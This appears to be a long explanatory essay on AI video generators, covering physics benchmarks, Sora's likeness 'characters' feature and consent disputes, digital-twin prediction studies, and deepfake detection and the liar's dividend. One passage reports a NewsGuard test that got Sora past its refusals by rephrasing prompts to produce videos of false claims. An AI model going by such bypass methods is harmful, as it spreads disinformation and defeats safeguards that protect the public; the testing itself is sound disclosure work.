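One study tested 13 open models on 1,232 clips, comparing each model's error on the original and reversed versions. The best model, LTX-Video-2B, had a larger error on the reversed version 58.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and people asked to pick out the reversed version were right 79.1 per cent of the time.

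A model could tell many forward clips from reversed ones just by learning that cars rarely drive backwards, without understanding cause and effect. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on clips that show a cause and its effect, such as a hammer smashing a vase, with scores on clips that don't, such as a car cruising along a motorway. Reversing a clip of the first kind also puts the effect before its cause, so a model sensitive to causes should score higher on those clips. LTX-Video-2B scored about 58 per cent on both kinds. The larger version of Wan 2.1 had the widest gap among the models, scoring 54.8 per cent on clips with causes and 48.9 per cent on the others. People scored 85.1 and 76.4 per cent.

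On 500 everyday clips, HunyuanVideo made a larger error on the reversed version than on the original only 25.8 per cent of the time. A model insensitive to the direction of time should score about 50 per cent, so something other than cause and effect must have made the forward clips harder, perhaps a low-level property of the movement. Comparing clips with and without causes should cancel some of this effect, but the remaining gaps are only five or six points.

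The study offers some support for OpenAI's 2024 inference that scale improves more than appearance. Models with more parameters tended to rank higher on the two measures combined (a rank correlation of 0.66), while the ranking was only weakly correlated with how attractive their videos were (0.10). The two measures are also the most direct tests in this section of what a network has learned, as opposed to what it can draw. But Xie and colleagues deliberately left out interventions, so a model could score perfectly on reversed clips and still predict rain when somebody switches on the wipers.

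### Ninety clips out of a hundred

Suppose, as an illustration, that a ball drops onto the exact tip of a wedge and should roll left half the time and right half the time. An engineer generates 100 clips from the same picture and prompt, and the ball goes left in 90 of them. Every clip looks right, and the error appears only in the count. Total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, adds up the differences for each outcome and halves the total:

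½ (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4

The measure ranges from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the sets have no outcome in common. A robot relying on the clips would wait on the left, with a predicted 90% chance of catching the ball, but would miss it half the time.

In *PAWBench*, Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of error in eleven models, including Seedance 2, MiniMax H3 and Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super. They used 25 scenes with known odds, such as a coin toss or a spinning wheel. For each scene, they generated 50 clips per model from the same image and prompt. The average distance from the true odds was 0.31, equivalent to a fair coin landing the same way up 81 times in 100. Cosmos 3 Super did best with about 0.2, and Alibaba's HappyHorse did worst with 0.43. Chance cannot explain errors this large, because models with perfect odds and the same number of clips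 would almost always average below 0.1.

In another 25 scenes, such as a flipped bottle, people can list the possible outcomes but have no reliable odds for them. The models generated between 42 and 72 per cent of these outcomes on average. Both sets of averages leave out scenes where too few clips ended in a readable result, which makes some models look better than they are. LTX-2.3, which covered the most outcomes, gave readable results in only 24 per cent of the scenes with known odds.

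An experiment with a pencil shows what may be going wrong. A pencil balanced upright should fall left or right equally often, and one that leans left should always fall left. In Wan 2.2, the leaning pencil fell left in only about 59 per cent of readable clips. Pu and colleagues then trained five copies of the model on different mixtures of pencils falling left and right. When 80 per cent of the training clips showed a fall to the left, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright one did too almost every time. When the share was 20 per cent, the upright pencil came closer to even odds, but the leaning one fell left only half the time. The copies had learned how often pencils fall left and hardly used the pencil's lean.

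The four models tested produced results closer to the true odds when each prompt named an outcome and, across the prompts, outcomes were named in proportion to their true odds. But this method requires the engineer to supply the odds, and the models produced the requested outcome in only 38 to 58 per cent of clips.

### Who marks the tests

Pu and colleagues' main experiment called for 27,500 clips, far too many for a research team to watch comfortably, so they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to read the outcomes. What-If World and *Thinking in Video* also use Gemini models as judges, and *From Evaluation to Enhancement* uses AI judges too. *YoCausal* used Gemini only to sort the clips by whether they had a visible cause. The main Physics-IQ score and Kang's measurements require no judge.

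In *What-If World*, Gemini's judgements matched people's on 82.3 per cent of decisions, almost as often as people agreed with one another (84.0 per cent). In *PAWBench*, they matched a human panel's on 81.3 per cent of the clips where both gave a clear answer. Random misreadings of a coin toss push the count towards fifty-fifty, which makes a video model look better than it is. Errors would create a false bias only if the judge consistently mistook tails for heads.

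*WorldReasonBench* (2026) raises a more serious concern, that judges that watch a video once tend to reward plausible appearance and miss errors in how the event unfolds. If so, the What-If World scores may be too high. Another concern is that Google's Gemini scored Google's own Veo 3.1, which finished second in that test. *WorldReasonBench* includes about 6,000 expert preferences between pairs of videos to calibrate automatic scoring. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, fifteen trained annotators scored the videos without knowing which model had made them.

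### Problems that video models can solve

Video models also succeed at tasks nobody specifically trained them to do. The best-known results are in the 2025 paper *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on Physics-IQ, gave Google's Veo 3 a still image and an instruction, then examined the video it produced. Across more than 18,000 videos, Veo 3 could often trace the edges of objects, complete symmetrical patterns and move a marker through a maze. It found a valid route through small mazes within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for its predecessor, Veo 2.

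Ten attempts per maze is generous. If all the mazes were equally hard, a model that succeeded on one attempt in seven would solve 78 per cent of them within ten attempts. LeCun's complaint that a generator needs only one good sample applies here too. A language model also rewrites Veo's prompts, and it might have solved some of the tasks. Wiedemer's team found that Gemini on its own could not reliably solve the mazes from the image, so at least part of the ability seems to belong to the video model. The video model has to keep track of the walls to draw a legal route, which is good evidence that it represents some of the scene's structure.

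### Testing robots inside a video model

The strongest evidence for reliability comes from robotics. Engineers often have several versions of a robot's control program, called policies, and want to know which works best. Real trials are slow, so they can test the policies in a video model instead. The policy receives a generated frame and outputs a movement, the model generates what the robot's camera would see next, and this repeats until the task succeeds or fails.

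In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025), Julian Quevedo, Percy Liang and Sherry Yang tested robot policies inside a video model. The simulated trials ranked the policies in the same order as real trials did, but the scores were too low for familiar movements and too high for unfamiliar ones. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks and compared simulated trials with more than 1,600 real ones. The video model accurately predicted which versions would do better, even in scenes with new objects or backgrounds.

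Generated trials can also improve a robot's performance. In *Ctrl-World*, Yanjiang Guo and colleagues trained a robot policy on successful attempts generated by a video model, and the policy's success rate rose by almost 45 percentage points.

These results are compatible with the inaccurate odds in *PAWBench*. The robotics models were trained on recordings of robots together with the robots' movements, so their task is much narrower than continuing any scene from a line of text. Ranking policies is also easier than getting the odds right. If one policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, a simulator that estimates 50 and 35 per cent still picks the better one. But it would be a poor basis for deciding whether either robot is safe to use around people, because that depends on the true failure rate. Quevedo's model also overestimated success when the movements were unfamiliar.

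## Putting real people into generated video: likeness, consent and digital copies

OpenAI wanted its simulators to include people as well as bouncing balls and robot arms. Its 2024 report referred to people in general, as "people that live within them". The Sora app, released in September 2025, let users put particular people into generated scenes, starting with themselves.

Copying a person can mean several different things. Suppose a user called Maya appears in a clip in which she accepts a job in Lisbon. The clip copies her image and voice. An imitation of her behaviour would also have to predict correctly whether she would take the job. An agent acting for her would actually accept it, and the employer would expect her to start work. A copy with a mind would have its own experience of accepting. The Sora app offered only the image and the voice. Maya's actions in the clip came from the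 prompt, which somebody else may have written, and from the model's predictions of how people in general behave.

### How the characters feature worked

OpenAI called the feature "cameo" at launch and later renamed it "characters". To create a character, users recorded a short video with sound in the app. They recited a series of numbers into the camera and moved their heads as instructed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches a social network*. Platformer's reviewer found the copy's face and body surprisingly good, but its voice sounded right only some of the time.

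The same recording served as the identity check. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported that the instructions were meant to prevent impersonation. Someone with only an old holiday video of Maya would presumably struggle to produce one in which she reads out the right numbers.

Users then chose who could put them in a video. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four settings: only the user, people the user approves, mutual followers, and everyone. Users could also write instructions for their character, such as never to appear in political content. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of always wearing a fedora.

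People could withdraw permission to use their character at any time, and could see and delete every video that included it, even drafts that others had made and not posted. Nobody could download a draft with a character in it, so deleting a draft normally removed the only copy. Once a video was public, people could save watermarked copies outside the app, and deleting the original did not remove those copies.

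Teenagers had stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) mentions unspecified limits on how others could use a teenager's likeness, and protections against unwanted contact or discovery by adults. If OpenAI's software detected a possible minor in a recording, it applied tighter filters to every video based on that recording.

Filters also checked finished videos for banned content. In tests built on thousands of hostile prompts, they caught 98.4 per cent of unsafe outputs in the category of nudity and sexual content using somebody's likeness. Rohan Sahai, who led Sora's product team, told Sequoia Capital that users were generating almost seven million videos a day. If one in 10,000 of those were sexual content using a real person's likeness, the filters would miss about eleven of the roughly 700 such videos each day at the tested catch rate. The number could be lower, because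 videos from ordinary requests may be easier to catch than those from the test prompts.

### Living people in other people's videos

Within hours of the launch on 30 September 2025, the YouTuber Justine Ezarik opened her character to everyone and asked people not to abuse it. One account then posted a series of sexualised clips of her, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Everything is fake on Silicon Valley’s hottest new social network* (2025). The account later disappeared. Ezarik said she was monitoring the app to delete anything that crossed a line.

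The identity check and the permission settings could not have prevented this, because the character really was Ezarik's and she had opened it to everyone. She had agreed to the use of her face, but strangers decided what she did in the videos. Thomas Dimson, an engineer on the Sora team, also opened his character to everyone on the first day. That night he was delighted to find videos of himself presenting factory tours in Chinese. Anyone who picks "everyone" arguably accepts surprises like that, but it doesn't seem fair to extend this to clips of the kind Ezarik had asked people not to make. Written instructions help, but people have to think of every unwelcome scene in advance.

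The boxer and influencer Jake Paul also opened his character to everyone, and viral clips showed him shoplifting and giving make-up tutorials. In a video on 8 October he jokingly threatened to sue, as Scientific American reported. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, he put on make-up as he spoke, and announced the next day that he was an OpenAI investor and that the videos had received more than a billion views in six days. If that figure is anywhere near right, the right to delete a video is much less useful to somebody who objects to it, because many people may see it before it is deleted.

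Other people appeared in videos without their consent. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some early clips got past the protections against unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The actor Bryan Cranston found that users had generated his face and voice, and he reported this to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025, Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI "expressed regret" and said that it had strengthened its safeguards (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* also reported that OpenAI had committed to working with the union and the agencies on further protections.

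According to the joint statement, OpenAI had required opt-in for voice and likeness from the start, though some coverage presented this as a new policy. Enforcement failed in Cranston's case. Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency had opted their clients out of Sora earlier in the month, and United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*.

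Unlike Cranston, most people have no union or agent to complain for them, and OpenAI's controls worked only inside its own app. In December 2025 the Business and Human Rights Centre asked OpenAI to respond to criticism of Sora. The Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* reproduces a complaint that most people have no practical way to find or contest fakes of themselves elsewhere online.

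OpenAI then relaxed the rule that people had to record themselves. In October 2025 it let users make characters out of pets and objects, as eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reported, but still not out of other people. At launch it had also blocked uploads of photographs of real people. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, ended that block and let users animate photos of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented.

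This was a bigger change than it may look, because the person shown in a character video had sat in front of the camera and chosen the settings, while for a photo OpenAI had only the uploader's word that the person had consented. OpenAI promised stricter filters for these videos than for characters, and still stricter ones for pictures of children, but it described no way for people to find out that their photo had been used. The policy had little time to cause harm, since OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora.

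### Videos of the dead

Users also found that they could easily depict famous people who had died. Tangermann described many clips mocking dead celebrities in *People Are Using OpenAI’s Sora to Mock the Dead*. They showed Robin Williams talking on a park bench and the children's presenter Fred Rogers welcoming the rapper Tupac Shakur to his neighbourhood. Williams's daughter Zelda begged fans to stop sending her such videos, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025). She wrote, "You're making disgusting, over-processed hotdogs out of the lives of human beings."

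The most widely reported case involved Martin Luther King Jr. KUOW's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* describes fake videos of him stealing from a grocery store, fleeing the police and acting out racial stereotypes. On 16 October 2025 OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would block videos of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that their families should ultimately have control. It added that the estates of other public figures could ask it to stop depicting them.

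The dead therefore came under an opt-out rule, whereas the living had to opt in. There is a case for the difference, because historians and satirists have always invented words for the dead, and requiring a family's permission would let descendants veto unflattering portrayals of a tyrant. In response to the free-speech argument, King's daughter Bernice said that many of the clips of her father "never rose to the level of free speech. They were foolishness", and pointed out that he had never held elected office.

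Opting out is also weak in practice because relatives usually learn of the problem by seeing the videos. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear who would count as a public or historical figure. A family whose son became briefly famous because of how he died might not know that it could opt out, or whom to ask. Zelda Williams also complained that strangers were sending her the clips, which no estate can control.

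### Peebles's plan for digital clones

Peebles regarded the characters feature as a beginning. In the Sequoia Capital interview he called it "the lowest bandwidth way" for users to give Sora information about themselves. Over time, he said, the model would learn not only users' faces and voices but also their relationships and how they had grown up, until it could function almost as a digital clone. The app would become a "mini alternate reality" on the user's phone, where clones would meet each other, do knowledge work as well as entertain, and report back to the physical world. He said "that is where we are headed long term" and gave this future as a reason to release Sora early.

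The plan treats several kinds of copy as one. More footage of Maya would improve the likeness, but to predict how she would behave, the model would need a good account of her opinions, habits and relationships. Even a perfect account would not give it authority to act for her. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether a simulated version of her could go and find her soulmate, Peebles said that anything was possible in the multiverse. Such a copy would have to predict whom Huang would love, which makes it much harder to build than one that only looks like her.

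In a lighter moment of the interview, Peebles put the chance that we are living in a simulation ourselves at "a solid 60 percent". Anyone who believes we are simulated has a reason to care about simulated people in principle, because we have feelings. But that is no reason to think that Sora's characters have feelings, since a clip of Maya crying only has to resemble footage of people crying.

### How well a copy predicts the person

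The best evidence on imitating individuals comes from studies in which a language model answers questions in a person's place. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. They compared its answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the participants repeated the survey two weeks later.

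In the well-known original result from 2024, the copies scored 85 per cent at reproducing people's answers, compared with about 70 per cent for copies based only on demographic details such as age and sex. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these scores are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, a copy that scores 85 per cent has matched only 68 per cent of their answers.

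Park and colleagues have since reworked the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate the participants. The new version gives the raw percentage of the model's answers that match the participants' own.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3 |
| Copy based on demographics | 60.4 |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4 |
| Copy based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 |
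| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 |

Predictions based only on demographics were barely more accurate than giving the most common answer every time. The fullest copies closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, so they had clearly captured something about the individuals. They also predicted personality traits better.

The extra information did not help with economic games, in which participants made choices about real money, such as how much to share or whether to trust a partner. The average error was 0.27 for copies based on demographics and 0.29 for the fullest copies, compared with 0.21 when people replayed the games themselves. The copies also chose the profitable option more often than people do. This matters for Peebles's plan because a clone that does business for somebody would make choices of this kind.

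A second group of studies is more discouraging. Olivier Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions each. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports that language-model "digital twins" built from those answers were 71.7 per cent accurate on questions left out of the data used to build them, or 87.7 per cent of the consistency people showed when answering the same questions again. The twins reproduced about half of the behavioural effects in the experiments.

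Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a team that includes Toubia, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies. These measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. The team scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If Maya answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Versions given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629, so hundreds of answers about personality, thinking and spending added almost nothing to accuracy.

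The twins did help somewhat with telling people apart. Across participants, the correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic versions. But 0.20 is low, because it means the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

The results differ from those of Park's original study partly because that study calculated correlations across questions for each person, whereas Peng's team calculated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everybody likes holidays and dislikes queues. If every copy gives those answers, the copies will correlate well with each person across questions, but they won't identify the one person who enjoys queueing. The new studies also covered subjects further from the information the twins had been given, while Park's copies mostly had to predict attitudes close to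 ones people had already described. A copy of Maya might therefore be a decent guide to her politics but a poor one to whether she would move to Lisbon.

Newer work has not removed the problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether language models could infer people's personality scores from text they had written. Many models stayed close to the population average, which produces small errors for most people but fails for anyone unusual. GPT-4, now an old model, was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. All these studies rely on questionnaires and set tasks. *Identity from the Outside* notes that the 2024 result does not show that a copy could convince people who know the person well, or stay faithful over time. These studies also don't test whether a video model can reproduce how somebody moves or behaves around other people.

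### Consent to an agent's decisions

Sora's controls depended on being able to delete a clip. But if a clone accepts a job for Maya, deleting the conversation won't bring back the other candidates, whom the employer may already have turned away. Permission to use her face, even when limited to "mutual followers", doesn't include permission to accept jobs for her.

People already consent to decisions they haven't seen when they hire lawyers and literary agents or give relatives power of attorney. This is the best argument that Peebles's plan could work, and it suggests that consent would have to specify what the copy may do. Maya could authorise a clone to answer invitations and spend up to £50, and require it to ask her about anything else. An accurate copy would need to ask less often, but on present evidence the clone should ask whenever something new comes up, which removes much of the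 convenience.

Accuracy matters more when clones meet each other. In Park's survey test, the best general-purpose clones matched their owners on 73 per cent of questions. If two such clones made independent errors, both would be right on a given question only about 53 per cent of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because negotiating is different from answering a survey, but two clones could easily reach an agreement that neither owner would have made.

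The clone that Peebles described also involves other people's consent, because it would know Maya's relationships and how she grew up. She can agree to hand over her childhood videos, but her brother is in them too.

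## What realistic generated video does to trust in footage

A fake clip of Maya accepting a job mainly affects Maya and the people who know her. But once anyone can make such clips, everyone who watches footage of strangers has to wonder whether it is real. They may believe a fake clip or doubt a real one.

Suppose a video shows a police officer beating a man in a cell. If the video is fake and people believe it, an innocent officer is in trouble. If it is genuine and people doubt it, the officer may get away with the beating. In 2019, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine footage as fake.

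More realistic video models make people more likely to believe fake footage and to doubt genuine footage. Viewers spot fakes by clues such as a melting hand or a ball that bounces wrongly, and these clues become rarer as models improve. Genuine footage also becomes weaker evidence to anyone who knows that a fake could look just like it.

A model can make convincing video without getting the physics right, as the first Sora did in the Physics-IQ tests. Grok Imagine came top in the 2026 audit of that benchmark, but in *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), viewers shown clips of somebody speaking recognised its fakes more easily than those of six other models. The versions and subjects differed, so the comparison is loose, but simulating physics well and making convincing fakes are clearly different abilities.

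### Why easy fabrication weakens genuine footage

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the effect can be:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of such footage if the event happened ÷ chance of such footage if it didn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. Before seeing the video from the cell, a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the beating happened, or odds of 1 to 9. If such footage is 100 times more likely to exist when the event happened than when it didn't, the video raises the odds to 100 to 9, or 92 per cent. If easy fabrication cuts that factor to 10, the video raises the odds only to 10 to 9, or 53 per cent.

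Suppose 100 out of 1,000 rumours are true, and genuine footage turns up for half of those, which makes 50 clips. When faking is hard, people make convincing fakes for one in 200 of the 900 false rumours, which adds four or five clips. When faking is easy, they do it for one in 20, which adds 45. The number of genuine clips is the same in both cases, but in the second they make up just over half of what people see.

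A viewer who believes all 95 clips accepts 45 fakes, and one who dismisses them all rejects 50 genuine recordings. Becoming more suspicious exchanges one mistake for the other, so the viewer needs better evidence to make fewer of both. A second video of the beating, also with a ratio of 10, would bring the viewer back to 92 per cent, but only if it came from an independent source, because a forger can generate two camera angles as easily as one. Events in a crowded square should therefore stay fairly easy to confirm, while an event that only one person saw and filmed becomes much harder to prove.

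### Three views of the danger

Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that fights deceptive AI, thinks Sora took only six months to normalise uncertainty about what people see in their feeds, from casual comedy to conflict footage from Iran. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), written after OpenAI announced the app's closure, quotes him as saying that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone."

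The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less worried about people believing fakes. He argues that misinformation depends mostly on demand, because people want material that supports their own side and will take it in any form, so a better supply of fakes changes little. He does worry about doubt, and after Sora 2 came out, he noticed that he no longer assumed a video on Twitter was real.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects people to cope with realistic generated video. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview from October 2025, he said the world would soon have to contend with models that can "deepfake anyone". He thought this would mostly be great, with "some adjustment that society has to go through". Courts and newspapers worked for centuries without video, which gives his optimism some historical support. According to The Decoder's *The long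 predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2*, Ian Goodfellow, who invented an earlier technique for generating images, once said that AI was closing some doors that our generation was used to having open. But people might adjust by getting better at judging footage, or just by believing less of what they see.

### What fakes do to people who see them

Sora 2 made it easy to produce fake videos. In October 2025, Rubinson and Chomnalez described a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online (*OpenAI's Sora*, 2025). Its analysts took 20 false claims that had spread in the previous three weeks, leaving out those centred on named officials, and asked Sora for a video of each, rephrasing the request up to twice if it refused. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt and typically in under five minutes. One showed a Moldovan election official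 destroying pro-Russian ballots. The four claims it refused included one that COVID-19 vaccines cause cancer.

The test measured whether Sora would make the videos, not whether anyone would believe them. All 20 claims had spread without Sora's help, as Mowshowitz would expect. Still, Sora may have produced more convincing evidence for some of them. The original post claiming that US immigration officers had detained a toddler used a blurry, cropped picture, and Rubinson and Chomnalez found Sora's version more realistic.

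They also found three Sora clips that had gone viral outside the test, all supposedly showing police detaining and pepper-spraying Antifa protesters in early October 2025. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many users seemed to think they were real even though the Sora watermark was still visible.

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler point out in *Beyond Credibility* that other kinds of visual disinformation are more common than deepfakes. A genuine clip with a false caption, for example, costs nothing to make and contains no visual errors. This supports the demand argument, at least for people who would have believed the claim anyway.

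A deepfake can do harm even when people know it is fake. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which some people watched a deepfake of a person apparently confessing to a crime. The video still influenced viewers who had received a warning. The same seems to happen in politics. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* which found that deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

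Generated video may also change what people remember. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of photographs and then gave them an unrelated task. Afterwards, some saw the same photographs again, while others saw AI-edited versions or AI-generated videos based on the originals or the edits. People who saw videos of the edited photographs had about twice as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals again. They had first seen the photographs only a few minutes earlier, so the study doesn't show that video can change childhood memories. But it is a reason for caution about animating family photographs, which Sora eventually allowed.

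### How well people and software spot generated video

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real and half came from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants judged correctly whether a clip was real 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

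Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, asked 87 people about 36 clips and found that their ability to recognise fakes depended heavily on how the fakes were made. People recognised 79 per cent of the clips that an open model animated from a still image, but only 43 per cent of those that Veo 3 generated from text. Shykula and colleagues used five-second silent clips of one person speaking, the kind of video that could make a politician appear to say something they never said. Their participants, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in two other deepfake collections but only about half of those from newer models.

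| Study | Subject of the clips | Generated clips recognised (%) | Real clips recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 61.5 | 63.5 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature | 57 | 64 |
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking | 52.6 | 76.0 |

In the study of people speaking, viewers judged 76 per cent of real clips and 47 per cent of generated ones to be real, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to judge a clip real when it was. By Bayes' rule, if half the clips in a feed are real, a clip that looks real to a viewer would be real about 62 per cent of the time.

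The fakes that were hardest to spot came from LTX 2.3, an open model that animated the first frame of a real video. Viewers called 25 per cent of these clips and 24 per cent of the genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell the two apart from the picture.

All three studies used silent clips with no account name or other context, which removed clues that people would have online. But the participants knew they were looking for fakes, which people scrolling through a feed usually aren't doing.

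People are also poor judges of how well they can tell real video from generated video. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants predicted they would get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the most accurate quarter predicted 64 per cent and got 82. Overconfident participants were more willing to share videos they thought were real, and less willing to share those they thought were generated. The study can't establish that overconfidence causes sharing, but the people most likely to pass on a fake as genuine may feel no need to check it.

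Detection software does not solve the problem yet. Researchers commonly measure a detector by how often it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. The detectors scored between 76 and 94 per cent on another deepfake collection, but between 44 and 70 on the new clips, where guessing would give 50. Retraining the best one on clips from a single newer generator raised its score above 93 per cent for three commercial models it had not seen, though it stayed at 70 for Kling 3.0. Detectors can therefore catch up, but they need continued retraining, and the choice of training clips matters. Retraining on LTX 2.3 made the same detector slightly worse overall.

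Asking a chatbot whether a video is fake is even less reliable. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported another NewsGuard test, which used 20 Sora videos. When the videos had no visible watermark, Grok missed 95 per cent of the fakes, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Gemini 78 per cent.

### Whether people now doubt genuine footage

Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, found that people are about 70 per cent accurate at telling real videos from fakes, and that they do worse with the real ones. In *OpenAI's Sora app may be going away* (Brumfiel, 2026), he explained that confirming a video is real is harder than spotting a fake because the only evidence is a lack of faults, which people don't find reassuring.

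Other studies do not show the same pattern. In every case in the table, people judged real clips more accurately than fakes. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, which collected 960 judgements of 96 videos, also found that people rarely called authentic videos manipulated but missed many manipulations. Participants in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues answered "AI-generated" for 36 per cent of real clips and 57 per cent of generated ones. That is less than half the time overall, which suggests a slight bias towards assuming that videos are real, although the paper describes a general bias in the other direction. However, participants judged only about 48 per cent of real nature footage correctly, so suspicion may depend on the subject.

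A single survey also can't show whether people have become more suspicious. The best comparison over time is for speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players judge whether a recording is real. Accuracy on fake speech fell only slightly, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust real speech. Players did reject more real voices, but suspicion is only part of the cause. Because the game used equal numbers of real and fake recordings, these figures mean that players answered "fake" about 50 per cent of the time in 2021 and 54 per cent in 2026, a modest change. Players also became worse at telling the two apart, probably because the fakes had improved. By answering "fake" a little more often, they kept catching about as many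 fakes but rejected more real voices. The players chose to take part and the recordings were different, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with public attitudes.

The same study gives Altman's view some support. Players averaged 67 per cent in their first five rounds and 71 per cent after more than 15. But the game showed them the right answer after every round, which a social media feed does not do.

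The most direct experiment on video is *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026). It split 100 participants into two groups, showed one group AI-generated clips and the other ordinary clips, then showed both groups ordinary clips. Although the AI clips were clearly labelled, the people who had seen them reported more doubt about the later videos and less confidence in their own judgements. Gregory describes the same effect on a larger scale. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show whether the doubt lasts, but someone who opens an app every day has little time between sessions for it to wear off.

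Some users of Sora, an app in which every video was generated, described similar confusion. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one who wrote, "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real." Others wondered whether the people commenting on the videos were real.

### Whether liars profit from the doubt

Doubt about whether footage is real becomes more dangerous when people can exploit it. Schiff and colleagues tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. They showed participants real embarrassing statements by former politicians, sometimes followed by a made-up response in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

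Falsely denying a scandal helped a politician when people had read about it. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* reports that in one experiment, 44 per cent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw the false denial. The denial generally failed when people had watched the scandal on video. In early 2021, calling the video a deepfake made no significant difference. In November 2022, blaming political opponents as part of the claim helped the politician a little, but saying that nobody could know what was true any more did not.

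A later German experiment found a larger effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the false claim rated one politician's leadership at 4.4 and the other's at 4.1, while those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0. The false claim also made people more likely to think the video was fake.

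Comparing a deepfake claim with an apology may exaggerate the liar's dividend. An apology admits the offence, so it can lower a politician's rating by itself. Schiff's video experiments instead compared the claim with no response. In the German study, the deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points on average, but the statistical analysis attributed only 0.20 of that to people thinking the video was fake. Most of the gain seems to have another source, perhaps that the politician had not confessed.

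The clips were also unfamiliar to most of the German participants, whereas people had some familiarity with half of Schiff's videos. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that this familiarity could have made those videos harder to deny. If so, false denials should work best when footage has just appeared and there isn't yet other evidence.

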